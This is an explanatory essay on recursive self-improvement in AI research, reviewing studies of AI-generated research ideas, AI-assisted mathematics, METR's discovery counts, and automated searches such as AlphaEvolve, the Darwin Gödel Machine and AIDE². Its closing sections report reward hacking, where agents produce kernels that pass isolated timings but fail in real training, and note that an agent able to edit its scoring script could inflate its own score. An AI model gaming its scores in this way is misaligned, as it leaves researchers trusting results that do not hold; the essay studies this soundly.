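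In his 2025 essay, Patel noted that the companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build training exercises in which models practised using web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that the companies would not bother to teach such skills one at a time if they expected to have an automated AI researcher soon, because it would have no use for a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

I think this argument is weaker than it seems, because a company can want both an automated researcher in two years and paying customers this year.

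### Building a searcher as the plan

The companies' best defence is that they can't name the coming ideas but don't need to. It draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually won by a wide margin. He singled out two such methods, search and learning. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of possible moves, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how strong players think. Sutton described similar outcomes in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

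Applied to AI R&D, the defence goes like this:

1. In one field after another, general methods that use more computing power have beaten people's hand-made ideas.
2. AI R&D is a field like those.
3. A company with a lot of computing power should therefore build a system that searches for research ideas, and worry less about its staff's next idea.

If this is right, building the searcher is the plan. A drug company that screens a million compounds has a plan, even though it doesn't know which of them will work. Pachocki's view that automated research is another way to turn computing power into intelligence is a version of the same argument.

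The history behind the first premise is real, but people invented the search algorithms and learning methods that won. Sutton's lesson is about what sort of method researchers should look for, and it doesn't imply that a computer will find the next one. The companies don't follow the lesson entirely, either. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that they pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and demonstrate their reasoning. Millidge compares this with the expert systems of earlier decades, which were programs built from specialists' knowledge and a standard example of the approach Sutton thought would lose. Sutton told Patel in a 2025 interview that he considered language models a dead end, partly because they have no goal in the world by which to judge whether they were right.

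This last objection bears on the second premise, on which I think the defence depends. Every field in Sutton's essay has a signal of success that a computer can use. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser gets a word right or wrong. The drug company has a test that shows whether a compound affects the disease. Without that test, it couldn't tell which of its compounds work. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that puts the general point well: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment".

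For making training more efficient, a signal exists, namely the computing power a method needs to reach a given loss. This is a large part of why Patel changed his mind. Mathematicians want to understand things, he argues, so a machine that settles thousands of random conjectures gives them only some of what they want. AI companies mostly want methods that work, and they don't much care why. He adds that even the transformer might have been within reach of a persistent searcher. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because many of them had already seen the uses of attention, the mechanism at its centre. (It is much easier to see the path to an invention once somebody has taken it, so this example deserves some caution.)

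For other problems the signal is missing or poor. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". He thinks the loop may stop after one turn if a system can't tell whether what it has made is any good. More than twenty years ago Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such a proof would be an ideal signal, but proofs of this kind are so hard to construct that the idea has been extremely difficult to put into practice. The signals that are practical measure only part of what people care about.

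OpenAI's two earlier deferrals show how much this matters. An investment return is easy to measure, but each attempt at a business takes years and costs a lot of money, so a searcher could not try many. Success at alignment is hard even to measure, because a system that behaves well in every test might be aligned or might have learned to pass tests. The Superalignment team had no way to tell the difference and hoped to invent one. Using a searcher to find faster training methods is a reasonable plan, but using one to find a theory of alignment is still mostly a deferral, at least until somebody can say how to recognize a correct theory.

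### Motive and truth

The charge contains two claims that critics often fail to distinguish. The first is that companies promise RSI because it raises money or hides a shortage of ideas. The second is that AI systems will not find the missing ideas. Zitron makes both within a few paragraphs, calling RSI a sign of giving up and also a "pipedream", but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

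Whether people stand to gain from a prediction does not settle whether it is true. OpenAI needed a great deal of other people's money to train larger language models, so it had a strong reason to say that larger models would be better, and they were. Good had no shares to sell when he guessed that 1978 would be the year a machine designed its own successor, and he was wrong.

A company's motive affects how much weight its promise of recursive self-improvement deserves. If the company would make the promise whether or not it believed it, the promise is no evidence for or against recursive self-improvement, and listeners should judge the matter on other evidence. Establishing that the company is sincere helps only a little more, because its leaders can believe the promise without being in a position to know whether it is true.

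It is also easy to think of motives. Daily Sabah reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to bring in regulation that would sideline its competitors. It also reports that the Stop AI movement calls the companies' safety commitments empty words, and that Marcus suspects an attempt to calm a public backlash. Several of these claims may be partly true, but none of them affects whether a computer can find a better way to train a neural network.

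## Whether AI systems produce new research ideas

Since 2024, researchers have asked experts to rate AI-generated research ideas, paid people to carry them out, and checked them for copied work. AI ideas have done well when experts judged them as written proposals, and worse once people ran the experiments. The clearest successes are in mathematics, where a proof settles whether a result is right.

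### How a system proposes ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built a fairly typical system. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and took each research topic through four steps:

1. *Retrieve.* The model searches an academic database for up to 120 papers on the topic and scores each one for relevance and interest.
2. *Generate.* It writes 4,000 short ideas. Each prompt contains six example ideas, ten papers picked at random from the best-scoring ones, and the titles of earlier ideas, which the model must not repeat.
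3. *Remove duplicates.* A second program turns each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and discards any idea that is too close to an earlier one.
4. *Rank.* The remaining ideas go through a five-round tournament in which the model picks the better of two proposals at a time.

Si and colleagues expected most of the ideas to be poor, but hoped the tournament would pick out a few excellent ones. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct, and later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran the same system with 500 ideas per topic, of which 138 were distinct. Generating eight times as many ideas therefore produced only about 45% more distinct ones.

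The models were also weak at ranking ideas. The best model judge Si and colleagues tried agreed with human reviewers about which ideas were good 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so there was little consensus for a model to reproduce.

Newer AI judges are probably better. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI proposals. The best of 14 models agreed with them 72.56% of the time, though that figure uses a different measure and isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The models had particular trouble spotting ideas that sounded plausible but weren't feasible. Elaborate agent software didn't reliably help with proposing ideas. One research agent lifted DeepSeek V3.2 from seventh place to second, but every other agent built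 on it ranked below the model alone.

### Expert ratings before and after the experiments

For their main comparison, Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one idea each. A model rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style so that the prose wouldn't give away their source. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, reviewed the proposals without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The overall scores were almost the same, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

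The experts were probably not at their best. They had ten days, 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compared AI ideas selected from thousands with fairly ordinary human ones. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, recommends reporting how many ideas each side generated and how much effort went into choosing among them. A company looking for ideas can generate thousands too, so it needn't care whether the comparison was fair. But it does need to know which ideas are good, and the reviewers' overall scores had almost no correlation with their feasibility ratings.

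In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. New reviewers then scored the finished work without knowing whether the idea came from an AI or a person.

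Before the experiments, reviewers scored the AI ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The AI ideas' novelty score also fell by about a point, while the human ideas' score hardly changed. The AI ideas' scores fell by significantly more than the human ideas' scores, but the final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. So the study establishes that experts overrated the AI ideas when reading proposals, but not that the human ideas were better. Every test that stops at the proposal is therefore less convincing.

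Experts can also overrate a proposal's novelty because they don't recognise what is borrowed. Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for it in 50 AI-written documents, including 36 new proposals from Si's system. The experts found that 18 of the documents either matched the methods of one or two earlier papers one to one or took a large part of their method from two or three papers without credit. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. Among them were two of the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The closest copies had passed an automated plagiarism check.

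The study had no human comparison group, and experts told to assume plagiarism might have found a good deal of it in students' proposals too. It is therefore poor evidence that AI systems copy more than people do. But it suggests that some of the novelty reviewers saw in 2024 was at best a recombination of existing ideas, and sometimes just copying.

### Proposals from 2026 models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with this year's strongest models. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the expert review. They gave six models the research literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another.

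A brilliant idea that nobody else had would also fail to match a human paper, so a low match doesn't by itself make a proposal bad. (Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the human papers most often and got the worst ratings.) Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 reviewers judge 192 papers and proposals without knowing their source. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored only about 4 points lower than the human papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, scoring 26 points below comparable human papers on expected success, so most of them were probably not good ideas that people had missed.

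The AI models often identified the same problem as human researchers but proposed a different solution. For example, some language models are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time, but fetching an expert from slow memory causes delays. In one paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses experts so that it favoured recently used ones. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and added software to predict which experts it would need next. A second proposal from the same AI model did suggest the human approach, so this difference isn't a fixed limit.

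The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems, because people publish the ideas that worked and nobody had removed the AI proposals that would fail. The reviewers also guessed correctly that 86% of the AI proposals came from an AI, though they suspected 39% of the human papers too. Zhong and colleagues didn't test any of the leading companies' flagship models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model, beat the human papers on soundness and contribution but scored lower on feasibility and expected success.

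In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The prompt may have caused some of this difference, since it gave the model a few papers and told it to look for gaps across them.

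*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested flagship models and ran the experiments they proposed. In October, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and four other models read seven recent papers on language processing. Each model, working alone or in a small team of copies of itself, proposed five low-compute experiments per paper. Another AI agent then ran each experiment in at most 45 minutes on a single chip.

A panel of AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposed experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way the judges thought few researchers would have listed. About two thirds of the experiments built directly on the original paper, and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the same check came first in all eight solo and team runs of the four larger models.

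These results are better than the older studies would suggest. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. The best of these may contain the beginnings of a new method, though most of the 415 are closer to tuning and recombination, and none amounts to a new approach to AI. The study's main weakness is that AI models did all the judging, and two of the three judges had also written proposals. There were no human proposals for comparison, and the papers were so recent that "new" mostly meant nobody had published the experiment yet.

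### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics avoids much of this trouble. A proof is right or wrong whatever anybody thinks of its style, and a problem on an old list was demonstrably open before an AI system solved it. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked several such lists in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), a note for METR. They counted three solutions in which AI had helped this year:

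- Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century.
- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem about sieves from Ben Green's list of 100 open problems.
- OpenAI's Astra constructed a "non-sofic" group, answering half of another of Green's problems. (Roughly speaking, a group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes.)

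The Jacobian conjecture shows how little work checking can take. It concerns rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of a few numbers into another list of the same length. For example, the rule that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*) is undone by the rule that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* − *y*², *y*). A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that whenever this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind undoes the first.

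A single rule is enough to refute the conjecture if its determinant is constant and it sends two different points to the same place, which means it can't be undone. A computer can check both facts quickly, however long the example took to find. The new counterexample works with three or more numbers, and the two-number case is still open.

A counterexample can answer a famous question like this one without introducing a new method. Unless mathematicians find other uses for the construction, it fits best under recombination, however important the answer is. The non-sofic group is a better candidate for a new method, because nobody had known how to build one.

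AI companies probably did not pick problems like these because they were easy. In April 2026, before anyone knew that a machine would settle the unit distance conjecture, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems of Paul Erdős, included it in his list of the ten most important. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's disproof followed shortly after Bloom's list. Like the non-sofic group, the disproof needed a construction, in this case one that Erdős had thought impossible, so it is probably a new method within existing mathematics.

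It is harder to tell how much people contributed. For what METR calls Anthropic's Riemann result, a staff member who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. (The result was not a proof, and METR still counts the hypothesis as open.) But METR warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

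### Proofs that people can use

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a much larger effort, which OpenAI reported in September 2026. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down for a fluid under a smooth outside force. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote around 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 13 million per agent.

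Days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that solving such problems is mainly a way to develop mathematical understanding. He thought a solution from a huge, secret computation would add almost nothing to mathematics. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes testing whether a proof improves human understanding by checking whether it gives readers ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems.

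By that test the early signs are fairly good. OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day another paper used a language model to inspect it and prove a further result. In a separate study, human researchers explained part of the construction and gave a clearer model of its core. Such explanation is part of what turns one proof into a method that others can use. So the proof probably contains a new method within existing mathematics, but nothing so far suggests a new approach to the subject.

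Tao's objection is weaker in AI R&D because companies care less than mathematicians about why a method works, as Patel argued. But a method that nobody understands is harder to extend, so each new one may take as much work to find as the last.

### METR's count of discoveries

A few famous results don't show that discovery as a whole has sped up. METR therefore plotted public records of discoveries in three fields and looked for a change around January 2026. METR used agents to collect the data and warns that it probably still contains mistakes.

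| Field | Examples from the records | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | The file-transfer tool cURL: 9 in 2025, 36 by late June 2026. The encryption library OpenSSL: 6 in 2025, 39 by early August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | Three problems from old lists solved with AI in 2026; new combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July | Some acceleration, but hard to measure |
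| Optimisation | Seven records, including a chess engine, matrix multiplication and the training of small neural networks | No clear acceleration |

The number of vulnerabilities found has risen faster than the number of important discoveries. Of the 15 cURL flaws with some sign of AI involvement, 12 were low severity. Across all software, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. Most of these finds probably come from looking for familiar kinds of mistakes in more places, which is useful work of the same kind as tuning and recombination.

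In mathematics, METR calls the evidence from old lists of open problems weak, and a rough calculation supports this. People solved 13 of Green's problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more were fully or partly solved in 2026 by mid-August, one of them with no AI credited. If solutions kept arriving at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in that period would be about 11%. Green had not yet marked any of the three as solved. Solutions to Erdős problems also rose in 2026, and many were credited to AI, but they had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain.

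The increase in the number of papers is even weaker evidence that AI systems produce new research ideas. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that preprints contained no more results than before, and that errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022.

The optimisation records matter most for recursive self-improvement, because two of them measure how quickly people can train a neural network. AI systems have improved both by tuning. One is a public race to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. AI systems had made five credited contributions to it, a fairly small share of the progress. The other is for training an image classifier. An AI system built by the company Hiverge cut that record by about 23%, which was not unusually large by past standards.

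AI companies may be making faster progress in private. METR thinks this is quite plausible, and points to Google DeepMind's announcement that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23% faster. That cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. If savings of that size compounded fully, it would take about 110 of them to produce a threefold gain, or roughly a year of algorithmic progress. So even a steady stream of private discoveries could leave the overall pace about the same.

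### From proofs to experiments

Success in mathematics could carry over to AI research in so far as both involve searching many ideas for a few good ones, but ideas in AI research could cost much more to check. Suppose that one idea in 10,000 is good. Checking 10,000 proofs by computer at $1 each would cost $10,000, while testing 10,000 AI research ideas with small training runs at $1,000 each would cost $10 million.

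Experiments also give false positives. If 1% of the bad ideas look good by luck, the search will turn up about a hundred of them along with the one real improvement, and the researchers will need further runs to tell them apart. Unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

Good judgement about which ideas to try is therefore worth far more in AI research than in mathematics. A system that could reliably place the good idea in the top tenth of its list would save $9 million in this example and less than $10,000 in the mathematical one. There is little evidence that current models have this judgement. Kanke asked each model to rank its five experiments before anyone ran them. The top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that it was a better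 choice than the experiment the model had written down first.

Models might learn this judgement from experience. Companies run huge numbers of experiments, each of which shows whether a prediction was right, and they could train their models on the results. In Kanke's study, the models' forecasts of their experiments were already more accurate than assuming the average success rate. Some improvements can also be scored automatically with little compute, and systems can search for those much as they search for proofs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agent that found seven successive improvements to its own code in eight days.

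But METR's results suggest that AI doesn't always speed up progress on problems whose solutions are easy to check. All seven of its optimisation records have a clear numerical measure of success, yet none shows a clear acceleration. METR finds this puzzling. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for faster algorithms, or the algorithms may be harder for AI systems to improve. If the difference is due to spending, AI companies could speed up their own research by paying for more searches. The extra money would help much less if the algorithms are harder to improve.

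## Automated search for better training methods and agents

Much of what people now call recursive self-improvement is a search by trial and error. A language model suggests a change to a program, and the search keeps the change if a test shows that it helped. Programmers have evolved code in roughly this way since the early 1990s. Older systems made changes largely at random, whereas a language model trained on a great deal of code can suggest changes that are more likely to help.

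### The search algorithm

Most of these systems are versions of the same short procedure:

```
pool = [starting program]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = pick a program from the pool, usually a good one
    child  = ask the model to change the parent,
             showing it earlier programs and their scores
    score  = run the child and measure the result
    if the child works and scores well enough:
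        add the child to the pool
return the best program in the pool
```

Suppose the starting program trains a small language model, and its score is the loss after ten minutes. The AI model reads the program and suggests the learning-rate change from the earlier example. The search runs the new version for ten minutes. If the loss is lower, the search adds the new version to the pool, and later changes can build on it.

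A greedy search always tries to improve the best program so far. This is quick, but the search can get stuck, because a thorough redesign often scores worse until it has been tuned. Many systems therefore keep some weaker programs that differ from the leaders. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two common ways to do this. An island model keeps several populations apart, and the MAP-Elites algorithm keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

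The language model itself usually stays the same throughout. Only the program it edits gets better.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. A fast Gemini model suggests many changes, and a stronger one suggests fewer, more considered ones. People describe the problem and write the starting program. They also typically provide the evaluator, the program that calculates the score, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). This preparation can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

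Google has used AlphaEvolve's results in its own computer systems. One result, a scheduling rule, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and made one widely used piece of transformer code up to 32.5% faster.

AlphaEvolve's most important gain for RSI is the one METR pointed to, a 23% speed-up of an important kernel (a small program that does one calculation on a chip) that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel used only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. This is still a feedback loop, since Gemini models suggested changes that sped up the training of Gemini models. But the loop is weak, and people chose which kernel to improve.

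A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next chips. In two days it had found better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Klarna's gain is far larger than Google's own 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already spent years removing waste from Gemini's training code. (All these figures come from Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve.)

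Meta has a similar system for kernels. In one case study in *KernelEvolve* (2025), most of the kernels it wrote ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as before, mainly because it merged two calculations so that the chip did not have to move intermediate results in and out of its fast memory. Human experts might well have thought of that, but finding the exact block sizes at which the merged version ran faster would have taken them weeks, and the search did it in hours.

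### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs other than itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the search to the agent doing the searching. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which required a proof that a change was an improvement, but Zhang and colleagues used a test instead.

The search starts with a deliberately simple coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the search picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

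After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of managing long inputs and a procedure for reviewing their own attempts.

All these changes were to the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and other software around a language model. The model that wrote the changes was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. People chose the tests, the archive rules and the rule for choosing parents, and these also stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such an agent could one day rewrite the code that trains its own model, but they didn't try this.

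Newer systems leave fewer design decisions to people. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform, because the agent with the best score does not always produce the best descendants. HyperAgents can also modify the strategy they use to improve themselves, according to *RecurSciBench* (2026).

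### Searching for faster training

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler program called autoresearch in March 2026. It repeatedly edits a piece of code and keeps each edit that improves a validation score, which measures performance on data kept out of training. It therefore keeps only one version of the code at a time. People supply the starting code and the score.

It's hard to say how much the more elaborate searches add. Srikanth and colleagues compared their company's production agent with autoresearch and five other agents on FML-Bench, a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks. Their agent came first, but the gaps between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between runs.

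Anthropic reports a much more striking result from a test in which it asks its Claude models to speed up code that trains a model. The speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. People chose the code, the goal and how to time the result, so the comparison between the two dates is unusually clean. It is strong evidence that Claude became far better at this kind of engineering within a year.

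A speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, so the 52x result does not mean that Anthropic can now train its own models anything like 52 times faster. Suppose engineers have already made a company's real training program 40 times faster than a naive version. A model that could make the naive version 52 times faster would make the real one only 1.3 times faster. Anthropic's staff trained a series of better models, with whatever help Claude gave them, and tested each one on the same task, so the 52x did not come from a loop that ran by itself.

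A-Evolve-Training is probably the search that came closest to running model development on its own. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, singles it out. A-Evolve-Training ran the whole later stage of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. People had still chosen the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

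### Does the agent get better at improving?

A search can produce better and better programs without becoming a better search. This is the difference between Yudkowsky's weak and strong self-improvement.

The most careful test so far is the one by Srikanth and colleagues, who work for Weco AI, a company that develops research agents. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries out solutions until the money runs out and submits one of them. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. An agent's grade is its average result over all *T* tasks:

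grade = (result on task 1 + result on task 2 + … + result on task *T*) / *T*

Each result comes from data that the research agent never sees. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The fixed budget stops an agent from scoring higher by spending more.

In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven of them, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites:

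| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (improving a weather model) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent is clearly better than the one the search started with. Its lead over the production agent is convincing on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the difference could easily be noise. The weather result is large but comes from three runs of one task. It is impressive that eight days of automated search roughly matched two years of engineering, but the search also built on that engineering, because the production agent did the rewriting.

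Throughout the eight days, the outer loop used Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, to rewrite a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. The improved agents never took over the rewriting, which matters a great deal for RSI. Srikanth and colleagues describe AIDE² as changing its own code, which is fair for the system as a whole, but the run was weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

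Srikanth and colleagues tested the stronger kind separately, in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop for three runs and kept the production agent in charge for three others. All six runs started from the same research agent and lasted 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with the new agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. The new agent reached that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, which would be important if it held up, but they consider the result inconclusive because each side had only three runs.

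The original run ended at 0.778, almost the same level as both sides of the ignition test. Perhaps an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash can't do much better on these tasks, in which case a better improver could show its advantage only by reaching that level sooner. A fairer test would use harder tasks and many more runs, which Srikanth and colleagues say would be prohibitively expensive.

The results for the Darwin Gödel Machine were more positive. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the original agent made every change, and the self-modifying version did better. So its agents did become better at improving agents, at least for a while. But the original agent was deliberately basic. An agent with a clumsy editing tool is bad at all programming, including changing its own code, and it can fix that problem only once. Weco's production agent had no such obvious faults, and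 its advantage from self-modification was too small or too noisy to measure.

Improving the harness may also matter less as models get better. On ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the starting harness on the same budget. But on MLE-Bench, the new harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance. A strong model may do some of what the harness makes a weaker model do without being prompted.

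### What the score stands in for

All these systems depend on an automatic score. Chen and colleagues, who wrote the sentence Salvaggio quotes about signals replacing human judgement, argue that a loop can get no better than its signal allows. They rank the signals from most to least reliable:

1. *Formal checkers*, such as the programs that verify proofs. A sound checker never accepts a false proof.
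2. *Running the code*, which includes tests, benchmarks and timings. These are reliable as far as they go, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. *Learned judges*, meaning AI models that rate the work. A judge makes mistakes, and a search will find and exploit them.
4. *The model's own confidence*, which costs almost nothing and is the easiest to fool.

Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has worked best near the top of this list, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. AlphaEvolve and the searches for faster training belong mostly to the second level. The bottom level does badly because a model that marks its own work tends to repeat the errors it made when doing it, so training on those marks reinforces its most confident mistakes. In one experiment they cite, models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no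 outside information, and the amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%. Adding a single outside check in the third round made the amount of new content rise again.

A search can also keep improving a score after the score stops measuring what matters most. Suppose a company searches for changes that lower the loss on web text. The search might keep finding them for years, even if the company most needs a model that can learn on the job, as Patel once argued. Nothing inside the loop would reveal the problem, because the loss would still be falling. Chen and colleagues call this frame lock-in. Somebody outside the loop has to notice that the question is no longer the right one, and agents' ability to do that falls under open-ended research.

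### How searches go wrong

A search improves whatever its score measures, which may differ from what people wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without doing the intended job. Srikanth and colleagues measured this by having their agents write faster kernels. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs and counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed there or lost more than half of its speed-up. This happened in 55% of cases with the starting agent and 32% with the final one, compared with 39% for Weco's production agent.

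The fall is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but the problem remains in nearly a third of cases. An engineer who relied on the isolated timings would have adopted many useless kernels. The final agent also fixed a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. That change helped, but an agent that can edit its scoring script could also edit it to raise its own score.

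Overfitting is a more innocent version of the same problem, in which a change suits the examples used for scoring but does not help elsewhere. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the best agent on the visible scores but not on the hidden ones. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) checked programs that four search systems had written for coding contests against the contests' private tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points in the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

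Hidden data doesn't remove false positives from luck, because scores on hidden data are noisy too. If a search tries 1,000 changes that do nothing, and random variation moves each score by about 1%, the luckiest change will look more than 3% better than the original, and the search will build on it.

A sufficiently capable agent may catch some of these problems. Partway through its run, A-Evolve-Training detected that its development score was reaching record highs while the outside measure stayed flat. It then began treating a high development score as a reason to distrust a candidate. Chen and colleagues think this is the most striking result. However, it is a single episode, and the agent needed the outside measure to detect the problem.

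Searches also lose variety. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs and found that typically about 30% of the lines of code a search added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, usually about five rounds before. This share grew over the course of all but three runs. In runs of 100 rounds, the winning program was usually only four to six changes away from the starting one, so most of the remaining effort went into dead ends. AIDE²'s final agent partly remedies the loss of variety by dividing its attempts among five strategies, such as a cautious one and an aggressive rewrite. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy.

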